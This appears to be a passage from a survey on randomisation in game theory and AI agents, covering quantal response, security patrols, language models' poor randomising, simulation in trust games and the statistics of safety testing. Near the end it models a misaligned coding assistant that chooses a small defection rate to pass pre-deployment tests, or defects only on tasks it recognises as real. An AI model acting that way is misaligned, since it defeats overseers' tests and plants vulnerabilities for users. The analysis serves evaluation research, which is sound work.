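Row can hedge by playing Up 14.6% of the time, halfway between the first two strategies in the table, which keeps about three quarters of the gain for half the risk. Milec and colleagues tested two similar methods. One searches for the best blend of the Nash and quantal Nash strategies, which in the lopsided game would find the 19% mixture. The other trains against an opponent who sometimes smooths and sometimes best-responds. They ran the second method on a version of Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, with almost 100 million possible histories. Against a quantal responder, it won 2.41 more than the value of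 the game, compared with 1.19 for an ordinary equilibrium solver, but its exploitability was 3.85, compared with the solver's 0.115. It gained about twice as much but was more than thirty times as exploitable, so it only makes sense for someone with good evidence that the opponent is a quantal responder.

Column can use the same trick on Row. If Row keeps smoothing at λ = 1 in response to whatever Column does, Column's best plan is to play Left just under 1% of the time, which holds Row to 0.73. This is more than the 0.61 in the table because here Row still reacts to Column's play.

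### Randomised patrols

Security agencies use both minimax mixing and quantal models of the opponent. A patrol can't be everywhere, and an attacker may watch it for weeks. In a security game, the defender commits to a mixed strategy over patrols, and the attacker observes that strategy before choosing a target. If the game is zero-sum, the defender is no worse off if the attacker knows the mix, because the minimax mix is already the best strategy against someone who knows it.

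*Who Let the Guards Out* (2024) describes how designers of patrolling games plan for an attacker who knows the patrol's full strategy and current position. They make the patrol's movements so random that even the patrol doesn't know its next step. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025) lists police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport among the practical applications of security games.

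If the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed, the defender may do better by announcing the probabilities of its choices. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes work in which the defender must both randomise and announce the policy to push the adversary into a particular response. The paper argues that this may not suit venue security, where anybody could become a threat at any time. The announcement must also be believed, and Černý notes in *Commitment and Coordination in Boundedly Rational Interactions* that usually only established market leaders and large government institutions can achieve this, although an AI agent might do so by letting others inspect its program.

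The best-documented use of quantal response is PROTECT, a system that schedules US Coast Guard patrols. Earlier security systems assumed a perfectly rational attacker. PROTECT's designers instead modelled the attacker as a quantal responder, which as far as they knew was the first real-world use of that model (*PROTECT*). For a trial in Boston, they divided the port into nine areas. According to Defense Media Network, the system produced a random 60-day schedule listing when crews should start, which areas to visit in what order, and what to do in each. Such a schedule has to stay secret because it lists the actual draws, though the probabilities used to generate it can be public.

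An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) report in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* that the Coast Guard judged the system's deployment in Boston a success. Attacks on ports are so rare that this judgment is little evidence of how many the patrols prevented.

PROTECT smooths its model of the attacker, which differs from smoothing the defender's own choices. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) models a defender who chooses security investments by quantal response. The noisier her choices, the less often she makes the best investment and the more she loses when attacked.

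### Can smoothing make an agent more robust?

The main argument for smoothing an agent's best response is that small errors in the agent's estimates can switch an exact best response to a different action but barely change a smoothed one.

The lopsided game partly supports this. Suppose Row believes that Column plays Left 11% of the time. The exact best response is to play Up every time, which earns nothing if Column always plays Right. A smoothing Row with λ = 1 would play Up 52% of the time and still get 0.48. But a Row who could calculate the minimax mix would do much better than either, even if it misjudged a payoff. If it mistook the payoff of 9 for an 8, it would play Up 11.1% of the time and be sure of 0.89.

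*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026) studies players who combine smoothed choices with risk aversion. Each player imagines an adversary who changes the opponent's mixed strategy to hurt the player, but who is penalized for moving it far from the real one. The player then makes a smoothed choice against this altered strategy. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of strategies in which every player is doing this at once.

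Gonzales and colleagues give a formula for one common penalty. If u(b) is the average payoff of the player's mixture against the opponent's action b, and q(b) is the probability of b, the player replaces the ordinary average payoff with

−(1/τ) ln Σ q(b) exp(−τu(b)),

and adds the usual entropy bonus. When τ is near zero this is the ordinary average. As τ goes to infinity it becomes the worst case.

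In the lopsided game, the imagined adversary multiplies the odds of Left by exp(−τ(10p − 1)). If Row plays Up more than 10% of the time, this makes Left seem less likely than it really is, so Up looks worse and Row plays it less. In the next table, both players have λ = 1 and only Row is risk-averse.

| Row's risk aversion | Up | Average against the smoothing Column | Average against a best response |
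|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| τ = 1 | 30% | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 27% | 0.99 | 0.73 |

Risk aversion helps Row against both opponents here, but at λ = 1 the entropy bonus still keeps Row's probability of playing Up well away from 10%. A higher λ means less smoothing, and when λ is at least ln 9 (about 2.2), a Row with unlimited risk aversion plays Up exactly 10% of the time and can't be exploited. Without risk aversion, Row would play Up 24% of the time at λ = 2.2. In this game, planning for the worst case protects Row, and smoothing weakens that protection.

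Gonzales and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained pairs of agents to make soup together in Overcooked, a simulated cramped kitchen, and then had one partner take a fixed, unhelpful action 30% of the time. Moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their performance, while agents trained with Nash equilibria or plain QRE kept less than 40%. When they paired agents that had not trained together, plain QRE agents did about as well as the Nash ones, but moderately risk-averse agents got two to three times the reward of their Nash partners.

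In this version of the stag hunt, the most risk-averse agents settled for hare and earned about 20 as a team, while agents who hunted stag earned nearly 60. An adversary searching for a weakness would be a harder test than the erratic or unfamiliar partners used in these experiments.

The theory appeals to designers partly because it doesn't require a special kind of game. Zhang and Mazumdar prove that, with an entropy bonus and a suitable penalty, a two-player game with any payoffs has only one risk-averse QRE if 16τ₁τ₂ > λ₁λ₂. If both players have λ = 10 and the same τ, that τ must be above 2.5 to meet this condition.

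A risk-averse agent can still be exposed if it assumes its opponent is risk-averse too. Zhang and Mazumdar simulate an inspection game in which the inspected player gets 3 for complying, 5 for breaking the rules unnoticed and 0 for breaking them when audited. At the Nash equilibrium, the inspector audits 40% of the time. As both players became more risk-averse, the inspector audited less and the other player complied more, presumably because complying guarantees 3. But a player who cared only about average payoff would break the rules whenever the audit rate fell below 40%.

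### Can language models randomise when they mean to?

We have so far assumed that an agent can carry out the mixture it has chosen. Most of the evidence suggests that language models do this poorly, even though they draw their tokens at random.

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, tested 20 models on rock-paper-scissors. They asked each model to work out the Nash equilibrium and then choose an action, 100 times in fresh sessions at temperature 1. All 20 correctly stated that each action should have a probability of one third. The researchers measured how far the models' choices strayed from this with total variation distance, the share of choices that would have to change to make the frequencies equal. Over 100 games, a perfect randomiser would score about 0.06 by chance, and a model that always made the same choice would score 0.67. GPT-4 Turbo did best with 0.11.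 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini scored about 0.64, and Qwen 2.5 Max chose the same action every time.

The order of the options in the prompt made a large difference. In a longer test of 1,000 games per order, GPT-4o chose rock 43% of the time when the prompt listed rock, paper, scissors, and 92% of the time when it listed scissors, rock, paper. If a win is worth 1, an opponent who always played paper would gain an average of 0.26 a game with the first order and 0.91 with the second.

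Guo and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the skew. "Paper" is the most common of the three words in large collections of text, yet most models preferred rock. The skew remained when they replaced the words with meaningless strings of letters and when they changed the temperature. Larger models weren't reliably better. In the Llama 3 family, the average distance rose from 0.17 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.47 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

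The models also fail when they are told the probabilities. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and none produced the right frequencies.

Newer models have the same problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested three open-weight models and three commercial ones, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They played a form of matching pennies in which Row should play Top half the time, however large its prize for matching on Top. When that prize was four times the other prize for a match, all six models showed an extreme form of the own-payoff effect, choosing Top at least 95% of the time after reasoning. People in an earlier experiment chose Top 96% of the time.

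Reasoning didn't help, because the models reasoned their way to a single action. In all 16 Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium mixture and then argued for one of the two actions. A model that samples every token of its reasoning at random can still reach the same conclusion nearly every time.

Showing models their earlier choices created a different weakness. When told to choose each of two actions half the time, five of the six models got close to the right overall frequency by switching actions in 80–99% of consecutive decisions. An opponent who noticed the switching could guess most of their next moves. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each action, while a fair coin would produce that split in about a quarter of sequences.

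An outside source of random numbers did work. When Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, their average error in following stated probabilities fell from 16–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what exact randomisation would produce in samples of that size. But in the game, the models could choose whether to use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were equal, but only 7% when Row's prize for Top was larger. Even with the tool available, an opponent could earn 4–14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Haiku and Luna, which used the tool most of the time, showed no clear weakness.

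If a designer knows the right mixture of actions, it is safer to specify it and have ordinary software, rather than the model, make the random draw. Copies of a widely used model share its biases, and Foster suggests that an opponent could learn a bias from one copy and exploit it in the others.

### Repeated attempts

In the games above, an adversary's lucky rounds and unlucky rounds average out. Some adversaries need to get lucky only once. If an outcome has probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it never happens in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it happens at least once is

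1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The sampling temperature affected how likely the customer-support agent from the first section was to deny a refund request. The table shows the chance of at least one denial.

| Temperature | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.6% | 55% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 18% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 56% | 99.97% | nearly 100% |

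If an outcome has a small probability p on each attempt, an adversary needs about 0.7/p attempts for a 50% chance of getting it and 3/p for a 95% chance. Making the outcome ten times rarer therefore only multiplies the attempts needed by ten. Even the coding agent that deleted the user's data once in 1.3 million bug fixes would have a 53% chance of doing so at least once in a million. With enough attempts, a smoothing agent will take every available action except those that something like top-k sampling removes entirely.

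The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same p. If an agent always gives the same answer to the same request, repeating it achieves nothing. The formula can also give the wrong answer when p varies. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 2% for half of all users and 0% for the rest, an average of 1%. Putting 1% into the formula gives a 63% chance that a randomly chosen user sees the outcome within 100 attempts, but the true figure is 43%.

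Repetition helps whichever side can fail and try again. If a patrol covers a site on a random 10% of nights, a smuggler who comes once will probably get through, but one who comes on 20 nights has an 88% chance of meeting the patrol at least once. The patrol can miss the smuggler many times and still succeed, because a single encounter is enough to catch them. Someone who can send an AI agent the same request a thousand times, without penalty or detection, has the same advantage.

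## What can be learned by simulating an agent that randomises?

Someone deciding whether to deal with an AI agent may be able to copy it and run the copy first. What she learns depends on where the agent's randomness comes from. If the copy has the same seed as the original and runs under the same conditions, it takes the action the original will take. If the original gets its random numbers from a source nobody can reproduce, even a perfect analysis of the copy gives only the probability of each action.

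*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) calls the first case pure-strategy simulation and the second mixed-strategy simulation, and illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Against a robot that picks each move with probability one third, a player with pure-strategy simulation wins every game, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the three equal probabilities, which don't help. If the robot's owner instead picks at random between three robots that can each play only one move, either kind of simulation reveals the move, because the random choice was made before the robot was submitted.

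In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain. In the lopsided game, if Column could see the draws of a Row who plays the minimax mix, Column would lose 0.9 less per round and Row would win 0.9 less, so Row would want to prevent simulation. But an agent's owner might welcome simulation in games where both sides lose out because one can't trust the other.

### The trust game

In the main example of Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, Bob's robot asks Alice to invest $100,000. If she trusts the robot, it can either cooperate, in which case they split a profit of $40,000, or defect and steal her money. The table gives Alice's payoff first and then Bob's, in thousands of dollars.

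| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusted the robot, Bob would earn more by submitting one that defects. Alice therefore walks out, and both get 0 when they could have had 20 each.

Now suppose Alice can pay 2 to simulate the robot before she decides. Bob doesn't know whether she will, and the robot can't tell a simulation from the real interaction.

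### When Alice can see the draw

If simulation reveals the robot's next action, Alice trusts it when she sees cooperation and walks out when she sees defection. She won't simulate every time, though, because Bob would then always cooperate and she could save the 2 by trusting blindly. But if she always trusted blindly, Bob would defect, so in equilibrium both randomise.

If the robot defects with probability d, trusting it without simulating saves Alice 2 but loses her an average of 100d, so she is indifferent when 100d = 2, or d = 2%. Cooperating always earns Bob 20, while defecting earns him 100 only if Alice doesn't simulate. If she simulates with probability s, he is indifferent when 100(1 − s) = 20, or s = 80%. At these probabilities, Alice averages 0.98 × 20 − 2 = 17.6 and Bob averages 20, so both do much better than without simulation.

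Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, prove a general version of this result. It covers games in which both players would be better off than in any existing equilibrium if the second player could commit to an action in advance. If the simulator gives up little enough payoff to simulate the draw, simulation creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the old ones, except in some games where the simulator's best replies are tied.

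The cost of simulating affects Bob's behaviour but not Alice's. If it rises from 2 to 10, she still simulates 80% of the time, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent. But Bob defects 10% of the time, and Alice's average payoff falls to 8. Above a cost of about 16.7, this equilibrium disappears because she would rather walk out.

Being able to simulate makes a better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the old equilibrium still exists. If Alice expects Bob's robot to defect every time, she has no reason to pay for a simulation, so she walks out.

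### When Alice can see only the probabilities

Suppose instead that simulation reveals the probability c that the robot will cooperate, but not what it will do this time. If Alice trusts it, she averages

20c − 100(1 − c) = 120c − 100,

which is at least zero when c is at least 100/120, or about 83.3%. Bob averages 20c + 100(1 − c), which equals 100 − 80c and so rises as the robot becomes less cooperative. A fully cooperative robot earns him 20 if Alice trusts it. One that cooperates 83.3% of the time earns him 33.3, and Alice will still trust it after simulating, assuming she does so when she is indifferent.

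Once Alice has paid 2 for the simulation, she can't get it back whatever she does next, so she will trust any robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time, the rate at which she breaks even on the investment alone. Bob can therefore choose 83.3% without losing the deal, which leaves Alice down 2 overall. To cover the cost of the simulation as well, she would need 120c − 100 = 2, or c = 85%. At that rate, Bob would earn 32 and simulation would be just worthwhile for her.

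This rules out any equilibrium in which Alice simulates. If she simulated even occasionally, Bob would earn more by replacing every robot above 83.3% with one at exactly 83.3%. No robot would then give her a positive return on trust, and she would lose 2 whenever she simulated. She therefore never simulates, Bob has no reason to cooperate, and she walks out as before. The result holds for any simulation cost above zero.

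Bob's robot commits him to a mixed strategy. He fixes the probabilities before Alice acts, and the robot makes the draw later. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. If Alice could see the probabilities for free, Bob would commit to 83.3% and earn 33.3, more than the 20 he could get by committing to cooperate. Randomising helps him because Alice has to accept or reject the whole mixture. When she can see the draw, she rejects every defection.

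### Why partial trust helps

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues then give Alice a safer option, such as registering the business somewhere with higher taxes and more secure banks. This would halve the profits but make it harder for the robot to steal from her. The robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
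| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Full trust still gives Alice an average of 120c − 100. Partial trust gives her 10c − 25(1 − c) = 35c − 25. Full trust is at least as good when 85c ≥ 75, which means c must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. (The paper gives this threshold as 88.3% and the earlier one as 83.5%, both slightly too high.) If c is lower, Alice switches to partial trust after simulating. Bob earns 29.4 from a fully trusted robot at 88.2%, but at most 14.3 from one that Alice trusts only partially after simulating. He therefore sets c at 88.2%, where Alice averages 5.9, more than enough to cover the cost of simulating.

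Alice could also get that 5.9 by choosing partial trust without simulating. If she always did so, Bob would submit a robot that always defects, which earns him 25 against partial trust, compared with 11.8 for the 88.2% robot. In equilibrium, he submits the all-defect robot 8% of the time. This makes Alice indifferent about simulating, because simulating lowers her payoff by 2 but spares her a loss of 25 when the robot always defects. She simulates 9/29 of the time, or about 31%, which makes Bob indifferent between the two robots. Alice then averages 3.4 and Bob 17.2.

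| What simulation reveals | Trust game | With partial trust added |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The probabilities | 0, 0 | 3.4, 17.2 |
| The draw | 17.6, 20 | 17.6, 20 |

Partial trust helps because it gives Alice a profitable alternative to full trust, so Bob can't push her return down to zero. To do this, partial trust has to offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Here, Alice stands to gain 10 or lose 25 with partial trust, compared with gaining 20 or losing 100 with full trust. Investing half as much, for a gain of 10 or a loss of 50, would not help, because it has the same break-even point as full trust, 83.3%. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that simulation helps in a family of games with several levels of trust, provided that some level beats full trust on this ratio, that Bob gains enough from full trust and that the cost of simulation is low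 enough (below about 4.8 in this example).

### Other games

It is essential that the robot doesn't know what Alice chose. If it could see her choice, Bob could submit a robot that always defected against partial trust and cooperated 83.3% of the time against full trust. Partial trust would then be useless, and Alice would be back in the original trust game. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that, in games where the robot sees Alice's move before acting, simulating the probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. Their proof assumes that the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both players.

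Simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob must separately choose the same one of two projects and then play a trust game within it. Each gets 0 if they choose different projects, and either can opt out for 1. Without simulation, both opt out. If Alice can simulate Bob, he usually submits a robot for the project she prefers, but occasionally submits one for the project he prefers. Alice simulates about 99% of the time to find out which. (The paper's figure of about half doesn't fit its payoffs, because a robot for Bob's preferred project earns him only slightly more than the other kind if she simulates, and nothing if she doesn't.) If simulating reduces her payoff only slightly, she averages nearly 10 and Bob about 21.7.

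Bob doesn't cheat Alice in this equilibrium because he would lose 99 if she found out and walked away. But if he sent the second kind of robot too often, she would start simulating every time, and he would then always choose his own favourite project. She would know which project it was without simulating, and the cooperation would collapse.

Both players are sometimes better off if the simulator can see only the probabilities behind a random choice and not its outcome. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a joint business whose profits Bob protects with a random four-letter password. If Alice could simulate his draw, she would learn the password and steal the money, so Bob would refuse to work with her. If she could see only the probabilities, she would learn that all 456,976 passwords were equally likely, and guessing would almost certainly send her to jail. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues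 add a similar password stage to the partial-trust game to construct a game in which simulating the probabilities helps both players but simulating the draw doesn't.

There is probably no quick general test for whether simulation will help. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether simulating the probabilities adds an equilibrium better than all the old ones. A fast method that worked for every game would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The result holds whether "better" means a higher payoff for both players, for either one of them, for the two combined or for the worse-off player.

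The proof uses a game built from a network of points and links. If the network contains a certain pattern of links, the game without simulation has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of exactly 1. Otherwise, its equilibria give payoffs of at most 0. Simulation always adds an equilibrium that gives each player almost 1, so it is an improvement only if the pattern is absent. Searching for that pattern is a known NP-hard problem.

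Small games are still manageable, because Bob needs to consider only a limited list of robots. In the partial-trust game, these are the robots that cooperate 88.2%, 71.4% and 0% of the time. Alice's best reply changes at the first two rates.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues argue that other parties may sometimes be able to predict an AI agent's behaviour because its source code determines what it does, and that simulation could become an important tool for deploying agents safely. Their results are theorems about an owner who can choose any probabilities for the robot, not experiments on AI systems.

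The theorems assume that Alice learns the probabilities exactly. She would more likely have to estimate a language model's probabilities by running it many times. A robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time will cooperate in at least 88 of 100 trial runs about 13% of the time, so she could easily mistake it for the 88.2% robot. Reducing the typical error to one percentage point takes about 1,000 runs. The paper leaves simulation by repeated sampling to future work.

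Sampling also undermines the assumption that simulation has a fixed cost, because a more precise estimate costs more. Bob may be able to influence the cost as well, by making the robot easier to analyse if he wants Alice's trust or obscuring how it works if he doesn't. According to the paper, he probably can't reduce the cost to zero even by paying her to simulate, because she would be tempted to do a careless job and keep the money.

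Alice and Bob also meet only once. If they expected to do business again, Alice could refuse to deal with Bob after finding an 83.3% robot, and Bob might decide that a short-term gain from defecting wasn't worth it. Finally, the robot Alice simulates has to be the one she later deals with. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that the other party could supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

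### From business partners to overseers

The two simulation papers don't prove that these results apply to an overseer. Alice could stand for an overseer deciding whether to approve an agent, and Bob for a developer who wants approval or for a misaligned agent that controls its own behaviour. Partial trust would mean deploying the agent with restricted permissions. But an agent can usually see which tools it has, so it could behave differently under restrictions. The theorem about robots that see Alice's move suggests that the benefit might then disappear.

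An overseer may be able to commit to a rule, which Alice cannot do. Suppose Alice had to simulate every robot and reject any that cooperated less than 95% of the time. Bob would submit a 95% robot and earn 24, while Alice would earn 12 after subtracting the simulation cost of 2. Both would gain, even without partial trust. The original result depends on Alice being unable to commit to such a rule, because after simulating an 84% robot she would rather accept it than walk out.

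Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, analyse an overseer with an even stricter rule. A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 tasks only if it never writes insecure code in a test. A misaligned assistant gets 1 for each vulnerability it introduces after deployment and nothing otherwise. It can't tell tests from real tasks, so it picks one probability p of defecting on any task. Its expected payoff is

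(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p × 10,000,

which is highest at p = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes the tests 37% of the time and introduces about ten vulnerabilities if deployed.

The tests therefore catch the misaligned assistant 63% of the time and make it behave well on 99.9% of tasks. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a similar disciplining effect in games where a simulator can test an agent several times before deploying it. But a pass is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks. If the assistant had a fixed 1% chance of defecting on each task, it would pass less than once in 20,000 attempts. Because it chooses its own probability, it passes 37% of the time, so a company that initially put the chance of misalignment at 50% should still put it at 27% after a pass. A well-meaning assistant that made a random mistake on one task in 1,001 would also pass 37% of the time, so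 the result couldn't distinguish between the two.

All this changes if the assistant can sometimes recognise a real task. Suppose 1% of deployment tasks contain something that could never appear in a test. The assistant's best plan is then to defect only on those tasks and write secure code on the rest. It passes every test, however many are run, and still introduces about 100 vulnerabilities.

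## How well can an overseer predict what a randomising agent will do?

An overseer may want to predict which action an agent will take next, or how often it will take each action over many runs. Randomness can make the next action hard to predict, but it has much less effect on how predictable the frequencies are.

### One action or a thousand

Suppose an observer of the lopsided game knows Row's QRE mixture but can't see the draws. Her best guess in every round is Row's more likely action. The last column of the table gives the range that has a 95% chance of containing the number of times Row plays Up in 1,000 rounds.

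| λ | Row plays Up | She guesses the next action correctly | Ups in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58.6% | 59% | 555–617 |
| 0.5 | 51.5% | 52% | 484–546 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 61% | 356–417 |
| 10 | 12.4% | 88% | 104–144 |

At λ = 0.5 the overseer's guesses about single rounds are barely more accurate than a coin toss, but she can predict how often the agent will choose Up to within about three percentage points. If an action has probability p, its frequency over n independent draws typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the typical error.

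For some purposes, it is enough to know how often an agent takes an action. At temperature 1, the customer-support agent from the first section escalates 20.2% of refund disputes. In 10,000 disputes, the company can expect about 1,940 to 2,100 escalations and hire enough people to handle them. That forecast doesn't help an employee decide whether the agent's next action needs checking.

When an action is rare and disastrous, the share of correct guesses is a useless measure of prediction. If an agent deletes a user's data once in a million tasks, an overseer who always predicts that it won't is right 99.9999% of the time. She needs to know how often the agent takes the action, and she usually has to estimate that from tests.

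### What a clean test record shows

A behaviour with probability p on each run has a 5% chance of never appearing in n runs when p is about 3/n, by the repeated-attempts formula, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n runs without the behaviour, 3/n is therefore an approximate 95% upper bound on its rate. If the rate were higher, the behaviour would have had less than a 5% chance of never appearing. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

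After 3,000 runs without an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 incidents. The tester would need three million clean runs to lower the bound to one incident per million uses.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning that observing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero. Observing no events also doesn't show that the risk is above zero. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), exact confidence intervals for rare model outputs often start at zero, and raising the lower end above zero can take extremely many samples.

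Like that formula, the bound assumes independent runs with the same p. Suppose 1% of prompts always trigger the behaviour and the rest never do. A tester who runs 30 random prompts 100 times each has 3,000 runs, but still has a 74% chance of missing the behaviour. If she ran 3,000 different random prompts once each, she would be practically certain to find it. The bound also fails if the agent behaves differently in testing than in use.

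Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test result should change the tester's mind. Suppose the tester thinks a model's rate of harmful outputs is equally likely to be some value or half that value, and runs 520 prompts, the size of a widely used safety benchmark. Kaur's figures imply the following probabilities that the higher rate is correct.

| Higher rate | Before the test | After no harmful outputs | After exactly one |
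|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 49% | 66% |

Finding no harmful outputs is strong evidence that common harms are absent, but almost no evidence that rare ones are. In the top row, finding only one harmful output would still be reassuring, because a rate of 1 in 100 would have produced about five.

A better test can help more than additional prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones. A single failure of that attack is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts in the middle row of the table. If the attack worked equally well on safe and unsafe models, the tester could not use its failure to tell which kind they had.

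### Running the same test ten times

Developers often test an agent by running it once on each task in a benchmark and reporting the percentage it solved. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examines how much that percentage varies by chance. The researchers made six coding agents by combining three language models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools). They ran each agent ten times on 500 programming tasks at its recommended temperature, and ten more times at temperature 0.

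Within each set of ten runs, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With typical variation, it takes about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a real difference of two points, and 36 to detect a difference of one point. A two-point improvement reported from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

Results on individual tasks were much less predictable than the total score. One agent, DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on average. In five attempts at each task, it would solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37.4% some of the time and 47.1% never. An overseer could forecast this agent's score to within a few points and still not know whether it would solve a particular task that it solves only some of the time.

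Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores steadier. The Qwen3-32B model on the same scaffold still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Rounding differences on the servers can make runs diverge even at this setting. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next sentence differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

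Temperature 0 did delay the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold, its median position moved from token 5 to token 56. But the agent did not become more consistent, and its average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at either temperature on that scaffold.

The variation also appears outside programming. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long office tasks in business software. Taking the best of three attempts instead of a single one raised the scores of four models by about eight points overall.

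### Consistent agents and predictable agents

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in how predictable they are. Suppose one always solves the same 73% of questions and never solves the others, while another has a 73% chance of solving each question. After trying each question once, an overseer can predict which ones the first agent will solve next time, but the trials don't help her predict which ones the second will solve.

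Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measure this difference with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC),

ICC = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance between runs of the same question).

The first agent has an ICC of 1 and the second an ICC of 0. Mustahsan and colleagues ran search agents 64 times per question on FRAMES, a benchmark for research across several documents, and GAIA, a benchmark for reasoning and tool use. On a sample of 50 FRAMES questions, GPT-5 was right more often than GPT-4o (77% against 64%) but had a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74). A company that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 would get more correct answers, but the answers would be less consistent from run to run.

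An agent with a low ICC can still be easy to predict. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.30, compared with 0.63 for GPT-5, and Mustahsan and colleagues call its single-run results essentially unreliable. But GPT-4o got only 6.6% of these questions right, so someone who always predicted failure would be right 93% of the time. The published variances imply that two runs on the same question disagreed about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's ICC is low mainly because nearly all the questions were too hard for it, which leaves little variance between questions. An overseer who wants to predict single outcomes would learn more from the rate of disagreement than from the ICC.

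Some of this variation may come from outside the model. The researchers counted any answer that took more than 120 seconds as wrong and used another language model to grade the rest.

The best way to divide a fixed number of test runs depends on what the overseer wants to predict. Suppose she has 400 runs, and the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs of the same question. If she wants to estimate the average score, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running ten questions 40 times each. But to learn how reliably the agent handles one particular task, she has to repeat that task.

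### Forecasting behaviour that testers never saw

A test that records only whether a bad output appeared barely distinguishes a prompt with a 1% chance of producing it from one with no chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures the probability that each test query produces the bad output, and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across far more queries.

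In a hypothetical example, a tester measures the probability that each of 1,000 queries will produce the behaviour. One query in 100 has at least a 0.0045% chance of producing it, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.67% chance. These probabilities are e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻⁵, so −ln p falls from 10 to 5. If the pattern continues, −ln p halves again each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| One query in | has at least this probability | |
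|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0045% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | measured |
| 10,000 | 8% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 29% | forecast |

The tester might never have seen the behaviour, but she can now expect a few queries in every 100,000 to produce it regularly. The actual method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fits a straight line through them, and extends the line to make the forecast. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts a straight line for a wide class of distributions. A version of the repeated-attempts formula in which p varies can then use the forecast probabilities to calculate the chance that the behaviour appears at least once.

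Jones and colleagues tested this by asking four Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

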